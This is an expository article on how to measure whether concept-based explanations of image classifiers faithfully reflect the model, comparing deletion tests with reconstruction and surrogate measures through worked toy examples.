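# Measuring the faithfulness of concept-based explanations of vision models with earth mover's distance

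## Concept explanations of image classifiers and what faithfulness means

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's decisions in terms of features that people recognise, such as wheels, fur or stripes, and scores each feature by how much it counted. Researchers turned to concepts because heat maps show which pixels mattered to a network but not what the network detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) includes a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a standard network labelled "shovel". Its concept method traced the label to dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and to ski pants, which people tend to wear when shovelling snow.

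That explanation is plausible, but it may not be true of the network. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. One way to check is to recompute the model's output from the explanation alone, using a stand-in function called a surrogate, and measure how far the two outputs differ. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose such a measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), and conclude from it that many visually compelling explanations are unfaithful. Their paper has several versions, dated from April 2025 to March 2026, with different content and numbers. The definitions and descriptions that follow come from the March 2026 version, published at the computer vision conference CVPR.

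### One image through a classifier

An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent an image, or part of one, at some layer. For example, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, turns a photograph into a grid of positions, each with a vector of 2,048 numbers that describes one region of the picture. It then averages these vectors into a single vector of 2,048 numbers that represents the whole image.

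The last step is simple. For each class $i$ the final linear layer holds a class weight vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, as long as the embedding $\mathbf{h}$. The layer multiplies the two entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a constant $b_i$ (the bias), which gives the raw score, or logit, of that class:

$$y_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_i$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, $p_i = e^{y_i} / \sum_j e^{y_j}$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit doesn't change them.

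As a smaller example, an invented network has three classes, three numbers in the embedding and no biases. The car's embedding is (3, 2, 1).

| Class | Class weight vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | (1, 1, 0.5) | 5.5 | 0.72 |
| bus | (0.5, 1.5, 0) | 4.5 | 0.27 |
| bicycle | (1, −1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.01 |

The network answers "car", with "bus" a serious rival.

### Concept vectors, scores and importances

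A concept vector is a direction in embedding space used to represent one concept. In the invented network, "wheel" is the direction (1, 0, 0) and "window" is (0, 1, 0). Real concept vectors rarely lie along a single axis and usually have nonzero components in hundreds of dimensions.

The concept score is how strongly a given image's embedding expresses a concept. Here it is the length of the embedding along the concept's direction, so the photograph scores 3 for wheel and 2 for window. The concept importance is the weight the explanation gives a concept for a particular class. The importances of wheel and window are 1 and 1 for "car", 0.5 and 1.5 for "bus", and 1 and −1 for "bicycle", since a window counts against a bicycle. A user would see something like "car, because of the wheel (3 × 1) and the window (2 × 1)".

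That adds up to 5, and the model's logit was 5.5. The missing half point comes from the third number in the embedding, which neither concept covers. This uncovered part is the residual. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, a method known as ICE, write the split out in general. With $\mathbf{S}$ for the concept scores, $\mathbf{P}$ for the matrix of concept vectors and $\mathbf{U}$ for the residual, all averaged over the picture, the logit of one class is

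$$y = \mathbf{S}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{w} + \mathbf{U}\mathbf{w} + b$$

The importance of each concept is the dot product of its vector with the class weight vector, so the importances together are $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{w}$. The equation is exact only because it includes the term $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{w}$, which has no concept for the user to look at. It also holds only at the last layer. At earlier layers, the rest of the network is not linear, so the importance of a concept such as a wheel changes from image to image. This is why Zhang and colleagues work at the end of the network.

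A concept can have a high score without being important to the classifier's prediction. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of grass in a picture of a St Bernard. Grass may be needed to describe the embedding but contribute little or nothing to the prediction "St Bernard".

### Where the concepts come from

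In the earliest of these methods, a person supplies the concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and random pictures, then train a linear classifier to tell their embeddings apart. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Their importance measure, TCAV, shifts the embedding of each zebra picture slightly along that direction and counts the share of pictures for which the zebra logit rises. At the final linear layer, the shift has the same effect on every image, so this share can only be 0% or 100%; ICE keeps the size of the effect instead. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent.

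The weakness of this approach is that its results depend on who chose the pictures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues learned vectors for the same 32 concepts in the same network from two labelled datasets. Both sets of vectors picked out their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In a companion test that fitted explanations directly to the concept labels, "dog" came out as important for recognising corn fields with one dataset but not with the other.

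Unsupervised methods therefore look for concepts in the embeddings and leave people to name them afterwards. Most use a form of dictionary learning, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out. They stack the embeddings of many images into a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and approximate it by a product $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^{\mathsf{T}}$, where $\mathbf{V}$ holds a small set of concept vectors and $\mathbf{U}$ (here not the residual) holds each image's scores. The methods differ in the constraints they place on $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{V}$.

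*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, which cuts pictures of one class into segments at three resolutions, runs each segment through the network and clusters the resulting embeddings. Each cluster is a concept, and the concepts ACE found include car wheels and windows. Clustering assigns each segment to exactly one concept, so a segment that shows both a wheel and a window has to count as one or the other.

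ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes an embedding as a sum of concepts, such as some amount of wheel plus some amount of window. Concepts can add to each other but can't cancel. ICE factorises the embeddings at each grid position before averaging, while CRAFT factorises the averaged embeddings of image crops. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the tenth of the crops that express it most and factorises their embeddings at an earlier layer to get sub-concepts. CRAFT measures importance with Sobol indices. It randomly scales down the concept scores and credits each concept with its share of the variation in the output, including variation from interactions with other concepts.

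*Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, 2023) describes CDISCO, which takes as concepts the mutually perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. ConceptSHAP, from Yeh and colleagues, starts from the model's output instead. As Kumar and Ahuja describe it, it searches for vectors that maximise a completeness score, which measures how fully the concepts account for the model's behaviour. It ranks these concepts by Shapley value, a game-theoretic average of a concept's contribution over the possible combinations of the other concepts. MCD represents a concept as a subspace instead of a single direction, so that "wheel" can cover several related directions. HU-MCD does the same on segments that the Segment Anything Model cuts out, to make the concepts easier to recognise. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular in work on language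 models, are small networks that encode an embedding as a long list of concept scores, nearly all of them zero, and decode the list back into an embedding.

The choice among these constraints affects how much goes into the residual. Fel, Boutin and colleagues rebuilt the last-layer embeddings of a ResNet-50 from its concepts on ten classes of the ImageNet dataset. The relative error was 0.54 for principal component analysis (which is closely related to CDISCO's technique), 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for clustering. The residual in a real network can be proportionally much larger than the leftover third number in the example.

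All of these methods, including TCAV, are post hoc, meaning that they explain an already trained network without changing it. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts a set of named concepts and then computes the class from those predictions, so the explanation is part of the model. The two approaches are mathematically close. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats bottlenecks as the supervised counterpart of dictionary learning, because both build on non-negative concept scores. However, a bottleneck model replaces the original network and does not explain how that network worked.

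Kumar and Ahuja hold that merging explanation and model in this way removes the need to check faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue by contrast that inherent interpretability must be verified like any other claim. They write about language models, where researchers had long treated attention weights as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on them. Their caution seems right for bottlenecks too. The step from concepts to class is faithful by construction, but nothing guarantees that the unit named "wheel" responds to wheels. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the bird features commonly used in bottleneck models were far harder to predict from a generic network's embeddings than the bird species themselves, with a median normalised average precision of 2.3% against 65.9%. They did not test trained bottleneck units,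 so the result gives reason to suspect that such units respond to the wrong things but does not show it.

### Faithful, plausible, interpretable

The interpretability, plausibility and faithfulness of an explanation are easy to confuse. An explanation is interpretable if people can understand the units it uses. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

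Results from ACE illustrate the difference between interpretability and faithfulness. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to spot the odd image out among six. Participants were right 99% of the time with concepts that ACE had discovered and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. This is strong evidence that the concepts are interpretable, but it doesn't show whether the network uses them. ACE also ranked players' jerseys above the ball as evidence for "basketball". This ranking could well be right about the network, even though it sounds wrong as an account of basketball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked for that class.

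Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because a person who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and not need it. The test should not use correct labels either, because a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes. They also argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, and where, instead of whether it is faithful, because every explanation leaves something out and an input on which it fails can always be found.

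An explanation is also meant to leave things out. The class weight vectors of a ResNet-50 describe its last layer with perfect faithfulness, but they contain 2,048 numbers per class, far more than people can manage. In a study of 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the share of concepts people recognised in an image fell from 71.7% when the explanation had 8 concepts to 56.8% when it had 32, and most participants wanted no more than 32. An explanation short enough to use will usually lose some faithfulness, so we need a way to measure that loss.

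### The formal definition

Write $\phi(X)$ for the model's output on image $X$ and $E(X)$ for the explanation of that image, which for a concept method consists of the concept scores and the importances. A surrogate $s$ turns the explanation back into a predicted output, and a function $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. Kumar and Ahuja then define

$$\text{Faith}(E; d, s) = \int d\big(\phi(X),\, s(E(X))\big)\, dX$$

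over all possible inputs. Despite the name, the quantity is an error: zero means that the surrogate reproduces the model everywhere, and larger values are worse. Nobody can evaluate the integral over every possible image, most of which would be noise, so in practice researchers average over a set of test images, and the resulting score holds for images like those.

The definition compares outputs, whereas faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg describe it concerns reasoning. They state the assumption that connects the two, which is that models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It is fairly safe to assume that models with different predictions reason differently, so an explanation that leads to different outputs has missed something. But it is doubtful that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, since a network that relied on jerseys and another that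 relied on the ball would agree on most pictures of basketball.

Even if we grant that assumption, the formula doesn't specify $s$ and $d$, and the invented network shows that both choices matter. One surrogate multiplies scores by importances and adds the results, which gives logits of 5, 4.5 and 1 for car, bus and bicycle. Another rebuilds the embedding from the two concept scores, as (3, 2, 0), and runs it through the final layer, which gives the same logits. If we corrupt the explanation by changing the importances for "car" to 0 for wheel and 2 for window, the adding surrogate's logit for "car" drops to 4, below "bus". The rebuilding surrogate still returns 5 because it never uses the importances, so the corrupted explanation gets the same mark as the original.

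The choice of distance $d$ matters just as much. The honest explanation gives logits of 5, 4.5 and 1, against the model's 5.5, 4.5 and 1.5. If $d$ compares only the top-ranked class, the match is perfect. If $d$ averages the absolute gaps between logits, the error is a third of a point. After softmax, the surrogate gives "car" 0.62 and "bus" 0.37, while the model gives them 0.72 and 0.27. Roughly a tenth of the probability has moved from "car" to "bus", and earth mover's distance measures that shift.

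Zhang and colleagues use a surrogate that rebuilds the model's activations from the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja use one that adds up the concepts' contributions, because they argue that the surrogate represents the arithmetic a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. Other researchers test the model itself instead of a surrogate, removing concepts in order of importance and recording how far the model's output degrades.

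## The view that faithfulness shows when concepts are deleted

If a network relies on wheels to recognise cars, removing the wheels should make it worse at recognising cars. Deletion tests use this idea, and they are appealing because they test causes. Comparing outputs on ordinary pictures can't distinguish a network that recognises basketball by the jerseys from one that recognises it by the ball, but removing the jerseys can, because only the first network then fails.

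The argument rests on a distinction between information that is present in a representation and information that the model uses. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) takes this distinction from causal mediation analysis. It calls the sensitivity scores of concept activation vectors correlational and contrasts them with the causal concept effect, the change in a prediction when someone intervenes on a concept. The embedding may well contain information about the grass around a St Bernard, but only an intervention shows whether the prediction depends on that information.

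Deletion also separates explanations that score alike on other measures. *FACE* (2025) defines a concept deletion score, which is the area over the accuracy curve as concepts are removed from the embedding one by one, most important first. It also defines a concept insertion score, which measures how fast accuracy recovers as those concepts are added back to a blank embedding. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports both kinds of score for a network that detects diseases in photographs of the retina. Four concept methods all had an accuracy of at least 0.99 and an insertion score of 0.98, but their deletion scores were 0.954 for LAD, which the paper introduces, 0.863 for FACE, 0.850 for CRAFT and 0.455 for ICE. Replacing LAD's language-based concept scores with learned ones left accuracy unchanged but cut the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507. Deletion is therefore sensitive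 to a difference that accuracy and insertion miss. Whether that difference is one of faithfulness depends on what deleting a concept does to the network.

### One deletion test, step by step

In the invented network from before, the photograph of a car has the embedding (3, 2, 1). Wheel contributes 3 to the car logit and window 2, so the explanation ranks wheel first. The test sets the wheel score to zero and runs the final layer on (0, 2, 1). The logits for car, bus and bicycle are now 2.5, 3 and −1.5, so the network predicts "bus". The test then sets the window score to zero as well and runs the layer again on (0, 0, 1).

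| Deleted so far | Car logit | Car probability |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5.5 | 0.72 |
| wheel | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| wheel and window | 0.5 | 0.38 |

An explanation that ranked window first would give car logits of 5.5, 3.5 and 0.5. The curve for wheel first drops faster, so that ranking counts as more faithful. The result can also depend on whether the test records logits or probabilities. In the last column of the table, the car probability rises slightly at the second deletion, although the car logit falls, because deleting the window lowers the bus logit even more.

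Ghorbani and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. They cut each image into segments, assigned each segment to the ACE concept it most resembled, and removed the concepts, starting with the most important. After five removals, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. They also plotted the results of removing concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance. These controls are essential because any network will fail once enough of the image is gone, so a drop in accuracy is informative only if it is faster than the drop from random removal.

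A deletion test uses the importances only to decide the order in which concepts are removed. An explanation in which wheel is a hundred times as important as window produces the same curve as one in which it is twice as important, provided the concepts are in the same order. The test can therefore detect errors in the order of the concepts, but not errors in the importances that leave the order correct.

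### Where and how the methods delete

Nearly every concept method came with its own deletion test. The later versions of Kumar and Ahuja's paper sort these tests by what they alter, how they alter it and what they record.

| Test | What it alters | How it deletes | What it records | Plotted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | pixels | constant grey | accuracy | concepts deleted |
| CDISCO, pixel test | pixels | constant grey | number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy | concepts deleted |
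| CDISCO, weight test | model weights | zero | accuracy | concepts deleted |
| CRAFT | concept scores | zero | change in the class logit | concepts deleted |
| MCD | pixels | inpainting | accuracy | fraction of pixels inpainted |

The grey in the first row comes from Kumar and Ahuja's description. Ghorbani and colleagues specify grey (a pixel value of 117.5, which the network treats as zero) only for the padding around segments when ACE looks for concepts. HU-MCD also works on image segments, and it masks them. Its developers concluded from a deletion test that it was more faithful than MCD, but Kumar and Ahuja's measure only partly supports this.

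An advantage of deleting pixels is that the whole network responds to the change. But the method requires a map from each concept to the pixels that show it, so a poor result may come from errors in the map. Inpainting fills the deleted region with plausible image content instead of a flat colour. MCD's horizontal axis partly accounts for concept size, because deleting a concept that covers half the image would damage the prediction whatever the concept was.

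CRAFT deletes concepts from the embedding rather than from the pixels. Fel and colleagues rebuild the embedding from the concept scores without the most important concepts, pass it through the remaining layers and measure the change in the logit. They used this test to compare two ways of ranking the same concepts, and on more than 100,000 images, ranking by Sobol indices gave steeper curves than ranking by TCAV scores. They report that the result also held for concepts from principal component analysis and other factorisations. This is a more careful use of deletion than comparing whole methods, because the two rankings share the same concepts and the same way of removing them.

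Results from different rows of the table are not comparable. For example, there is no way to convert a loss of accuracy after greying out five concepts into a drop in a logit after zeroing five scores.

### The difficulty of deleting exactly one concept

A deletion should remove all of a concept and nothing else. Kumar and Ahuja object that no one knows how to do this, and point to work on pixel heat maps, where the usual fill values don't guarantee it. For example, filling in a car's wheel with grey still leaves a disc under the car. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits the developers of ROAD, a test for heat maps, with showing that the outline of the deleted region leaks information about the class. Fel and colleagues similarly say that ACE's grey padding introduces artefacts, so they used plain rectangular crops for CRAFT instead.

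Setting a concept score to zero is also a choice, even if working with scores seems cleaner. Suppose the average photograph in the invented network's training set scores 2 for wheel and 0.5 for window. One could argue that "no information about wheels" means a score of 2, not 0. Replacing the car's wheel score with this average lowers the car logit by 1 instead of 3, and the network still classifies the image as a car. Replacing the window score with its average lowers the logit by 1.5 instead of 2. Switching from zeros to averages therefore makes window, rather than wheel, the more important concept.

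A further ambiguity appears when the concept vectors are not perpendicular. Keep wheel at (1, 0, 0), but let the window vector lean towards it, at (0.6, 0.8, 0), as it might if most windows in the training pictures belonged to things with wheels. The first two numbers of the embedding, 3 and 2, are then the sum of 1.5 times wheel and 2.5 times window. There are two reasonable ways to delete wheel:

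- Drop the wheel term from the sum. This leaves (1.5, 2, 1), which still points partly along the wheel direction because the window vector does. The car logit is 4, the bus logit is 3.75, and the answer is still "car".
- Remove everything that lies along the wheel direction. This leaves (0, 2, 1), which has also lost part of the window. The answer is "bus".

The first option deletes too little, the second deletes too much, and no third option is obviously right. The choice is unnecessary only if the concepts are perpendicular, as they are in CDISCO. But Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) point out in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* that a network's concepts don't have to be perpendicular, and give the parts of an animal as an example.

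The April 2025 version of *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, by Kumar, Ahuja and Dalal, includes a demonstration on a single image of a face, with 12 concepts. The deletion curve changed with the method of deletion. One image can't show how large the effect usually is, but it does show that the problem occurs in a real network as well as in made-up numerical examples.

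A principled alternative to a fixed fill value is to average the model's output over all the values the missing feature could plausibly take, given the rest of the picture. Kumar and Ahuja accept that this method, called marginalisation, is more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation because the tester must estimate averages over a very large space of possible images.

### Inputs unlike the training data

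The other objection is that deleting a concept can produce an image unlike any in the training data, such as a car with grey discs for wheels, and a highly non-linear network can behave unpredictably on such an input. If its accuracy falls, the cause may be the missing wheels or the strangeness of the image. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers altered how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, so that explanations built from those inputs failed to reveal features the model relied on for real ones.

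The April 2025 version of the paper tests whether deleting concepts inside the network, rather than pixels, also produces out-of-distribution data. It deletes ten concepts in turn at a middle layer and runs an out-of-distribution detector on the altered embeddings. When the concepts came from K-means clustering, the detector flagged more embeddings as more concepts were deleted. With factorisation, the increase began at the seventh deletion. With principal component analysis, the detector flagged none.

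This supports the objection less strongly than it may seem. Most of the information in a deletion curve lies near its start, where the important concepts are deleted, and with factorisation the detector flagged none of the first six deletions. The result for principal component analysis suggests that particular kinds of concept cause the problem, rather than deletion itself. But an embedding that isn't flagged may still be unrealistic, since the detector can detect only the kinds of abnormality it tests for.

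Kumar and Ahuja concede that the problem is milder at the final layer. The logit there is a linear function of the embedding, so it is a sum of contributions, and deleting a concept subtracts exactly that concept's contribution, however odd the remaining embedding is.

The concession is valid, but it applies only to tests that intervene at the last layer. ACE, MCD, HU-MCD and CDISCO's pixel test all alter the image, which then passes through the entire non-linear network. Deletion at the last layer is also less informative, because anyone with the weights can calculate the effect of each deletion in advance by multiplying two vectors. Deletion is potentially most informative in the earlier layers, where this shortcut doesn't exist, but unrealistic embeddings can also do the most harm there.

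### Repairs

Researchers who work on heat maps met these problems first, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* reviews several remedies they have tried. ROAR deletes the supposedly important content and then retrains the model on the altered data, so that its training includes grey patches. ROAD skips the retraining, which takes a lot of computation, and fills the deleted regions with imputed values. F-Fidelity and GOAR are later attempts to keep unfamiliar inputs from distorting the evaluation.

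Retraining removes the strangeness but produces a different network. If the original relied on jerseys, the retrained one may learn to use the ball and do just as well. Jerseys would then seem unimportant, even though the original network relied on them heavily. Better filling of the deleted regions seems more promising for questions about one particular trained model.

The video paper's method regenerates the input without the content in question and leaves the model unchanged. As a control, it also deletes the same number of randomly chosen items, much as Ghorbani and colleagues did with their random order. The paper raises a separate concern about tests like CRAFT's, which intervene inside the model being explained, so the intervention and the explanation share parameters. If a concept vector misrepresents "wheel", the intervention will also delete the wrong thing, and the test may not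 expose the error.

Other recent work uses deletion to define the explanation itself. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of concepts whose erasure from the embedding changes the prediction. By definition, such an explanation passes a deletion test that uses the same form of erasure. But whether a set of concepts qualifies still depends on how they are erased. In the invented network, wheel alone is a contrastive explanation of "car" if erasing means setting the score to zero, but not if it means substituting the average of 2.

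Defenders of deletion can also make the more modest claim that the ranking of explanation methods might stay the same even if the curves shift with the method of deletion. A ranking is often all a researcher needs. The face image doesn't refute this claim, but nothing guarantees that it's true. When averages replaced zeros in the example above, wheel and window changed places, so an explanation that ranked wheel first would come first in only one version of the test. A researcher who wants to rely on a ranking should repeat the test with several kinds of deletion and check that the order holds.

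Even with better filling, uninformative explanations can do well on deletion tests. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) studies a related criterion for explanations that consist of part of the input. It calls such an explanation "deletion sufficient" if the prediction stays the same whatever else is deleted. The whole input always meets this criterion, although it explains nothing. A single node also meets it when a classifier has labelled a graph as free of cycles, because deleting pieces of such a graph can never create a cycle. Similarly, a single "concept" that covered the whole embedding would produce an excellent deletion curve, because deleting it would destroy the prediction in one step.

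Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion is too unreliable to measure faithfulness, and they avoid it. But they accept it for some other purposes. PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder for vision models, comes with a test that masks individual concepts and records the loss of accuracy, and they consider this test suitable for studying how a model behaves rather than for explaining a prediction. That distinction seems fair for interventions in general, though it means measuring faithfulness without the causal evidence that made deletion attractive.

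Deletion in concept space also depends on how accurately the concepts reconstruct the embedding. CRAFT's test rebuilds the embedding from the remaining concepts, so it drops the residual along with the deleted concepts. In the invented network, this lowers the car logit by half a point before any concept is deleted. In a real network, the residual can be a large part of the embedding, and a deletion curve based on such a poor reconstruction is unreliable.

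## The view that a faithful explanation can rebuild the model's internal state

Some researchers test faithfulness by reconstruction. They rebuild the embedding from the concept scores alone, run the rest of the unchanged model on it, and compare the result with the model's original output.

The later layers of a network get all their information about the image from the embedding. If the concept scores are enough to rebuild the embedding, the explanation has kept all the information those layers need. This test also doesn't require removing anything from the image, so researchers don't have to decide what should replace a missing part, such as a car's wheels.

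The test also works at any layer, including the earlier ones, where a concept has no fixed importance. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a model whose answer depends only on whether the number of features present is odd or even. Adding a feature always flips the answer, sometimes to yes and sometimes to no, so a weighted sum of the features can't reproduce the model, even though the features together determine every answer. A test that rebuilds the embedding and runs the model would correctly show that nothing is missing. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that their measure, which adds up concept contributions, doesn't apply to intermediate layers.

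### Running ICE's factorisation backwards

The test that Zhang and colleagues designed for ICE splits the network $F$ at layer $l$ into a lower part $E_l$, which produces the embeddings, and an upper part $C_l$, which classifies them. The factorisation $R$ turns embeddings into concept scores, and $R'$ turns scores back into embeddings by multiplying each concept vector by its score and adding up the results. The surrogate for an image $I$ is

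$$\hat F(I) = C_l\big(R'(R(E_l(I)))\big)$$

For the car in the invented network, $R'$ gives the rebuilt embedding (3, 2, 0), with its car logit of 5 instead of 5.5.

Zhang and colleagues report two measures. One is top-1 agreement, the share of images for which $F$ and $\hat F$ choose the same class. The other is the relative error on the logit of the true class $t$:

$$\frac{\sum_I |F_t(I) - \hat F_t(I)|}{\sum_I |F_t(I)| + \epsilon}$$

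The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For the car alone, the error is 0.5 / 5.5, or about 9%. Kumar and Ahuja instead average each image's own ratio, which gives more weight to images with small logits and so produces a different number.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on two ResNet-50 networks, one for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and one for 200 bird species. They factorised each class separately, using 5 to 50 concepts. Principal component analysis scored best on both measures. Non-negative factorisation came close, though it fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and clustering was worst. With 30 or more concepts, the surrogates from the two better methods were accurate enough to replace the original classifier and lose only 2–5% in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest making this replacement where correct explanations matter most, because the explanation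 would then describe the classifier in use exactly.

The agreement figures are based on only the top five classes, which makes agreement easier to reach than it would be across all classes. A surrogate could give its highest logit to some other class and still count as agreeing with the model.

Principal component analysis produced the most faithful concepts, but they were also the hardest to understand. In a separate experiment, participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, they chose correctly 74% of the time with non-negative factorisation, 66% with clustering and 38% with principal component analysis. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour non-negative factorisation, which is slightly less faithful than principal component analysis but much easier to interpret.

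### ConceptSHAP's completeness score

ICE can run backwards because a factorisation comes with its own way of rebuilding the embedding. Many sets of concepts, such as those that people supply, don't. Yeh and colleagues solve this by training a function $g$ that maps concept scores to an embedding. Their completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}$$

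Here $v(x)$ is the concept scores of image $x$, $f$ is the whole model, $h$ is its upper layers, $y$ is the correct label and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The supremum means using the best possible $g$, which Yeh and colleagues approximate with a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. They train it to make the correct label likely, not to match the original embedding. If a model correctly classifies 90% of pictures from 50 animal classes and the surrogate correctly classifies 85%, completeness is (0.85 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.94.

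*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests computing the score for concepts that users have labelled themselves. A low score means the model relies on something they haven't labelled yet.

Yeh and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the correct answer. Participants who saw examples of the discovered concepts identified all five shapes with ConceptSHAP, compared with an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis and 3.0 with ACE. This is good evidence because it was known in advance which shapes mattered, although only eight people judged each method. ConceptSHAP also had the highest completeness on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, but that result is less informative because ConceptSHAP, unlike the other methods, searches for concepts that maximise completeness.

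On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. The classifier had only two classes and was right 90% of the time, so 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Reaching this score with four concepts is easier here than when classifying 50 animals, since a single number for how positive a review is might be enough.

The formula counts correct labels, when it should count agreement with the model. In the animal example, the surrogate could be right about every picture the model gets wrong, so the two could disagree on a quarter of the pictures. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against using correct labels applies here. Replacing $y$ with the model's prediction would fix the problem.

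### Sparse autoencoders and downstream loss

Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct embeddings. In the design from *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the encoder computes a score for every concept, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies the remaining scores by their concept vectors and adds them up. Training minimises the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. Gao and colleagues report this error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average embedding.

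However, a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small error in the output, even at the last layer. Here are two attempts to rebuild the car's embedding of (3, 2, 1):

| Rebuilt embedding | Squared error | Logits for car, bus, bicycle | Car probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | 1 | 5, 4.5, 1 | 0.62 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 6, 5, 2 | 0.72 |

The second attempt has twice the squared error, but it reproduces the model's probabilities exactly because it raises all three logits by 0.5. Yeh and colleagues warn that a small reconstruction error at an earlier layer can also grow as it passes through the non-linear layers above.

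Perfect reconstruction wouldn't guarantee a useful explanation either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large autoencoder could assign a separate concept to every possible embedding. It would reconstruct each embedding perfectly with a single active concept but reveal no structure.

For these reasons, they also measure downstream loss. They replace the embedding inside a language model with its reconstruction, let the model finish its computation and see how much its predictions change. One measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, usually written

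$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}$$

where $p$ holds the model's original probabilities and $\hat p$ the new ones. Another is the increase in cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For the embedding (3, 2, 0), the KL divergence is 0.026, and cross-entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.49.

When Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active concepts and varied only the size of the autoencoder, they found a clean power law between reconstruction error and both downstream losses. Kumar and Ahuja's objection that there is no clear mapping from reconstruction error to prediction error is therefore too strong for autoencoders of a single design. But it holds between designs, since Gao and colleagues' design had a lower downstream loss than others with the same reconstruction error. This is a reason to report several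 measures together, as *SAEBench* (2025) does for hundreds of open autoencoders trained on language models.

It is harder to say whether a given downstream loss is large, because the answer depends on what the loss is compared with. Earlier work compared it with the loss after setting the whole embedding to zero. By that standard, an autoencoder with 16 million concepts that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the performance. However, zeroing the embedding does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much computation it would take to train a language model that predicts equally well. When GPT-4 runs on the same autoencoder's reconstruction, it predicts only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation.

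Kumar and Ahuja accept KL divergence and cross-entropy for comparing autoencoders but not for judging a single one, which is partly why they propose earth mover's distance. The training-compute comparison is easier to interpret, but for an image classifier it would require several similar networks trained with different amounts of compute.

Gao and colleagues studied only language models. Evaluations of vision autoencoders have been more varied. Kumar and Ahuja report that *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) also uses downstream losses. PatchSAE's evaluation masks concepts, so it belongs with the deletion tests. Archetypal SAE is a 2025 design meant to be more robust. The measure closest to faithfulness in its evaluation finds the concept vector most similar in direction to each class weight vector and averages these similarities.

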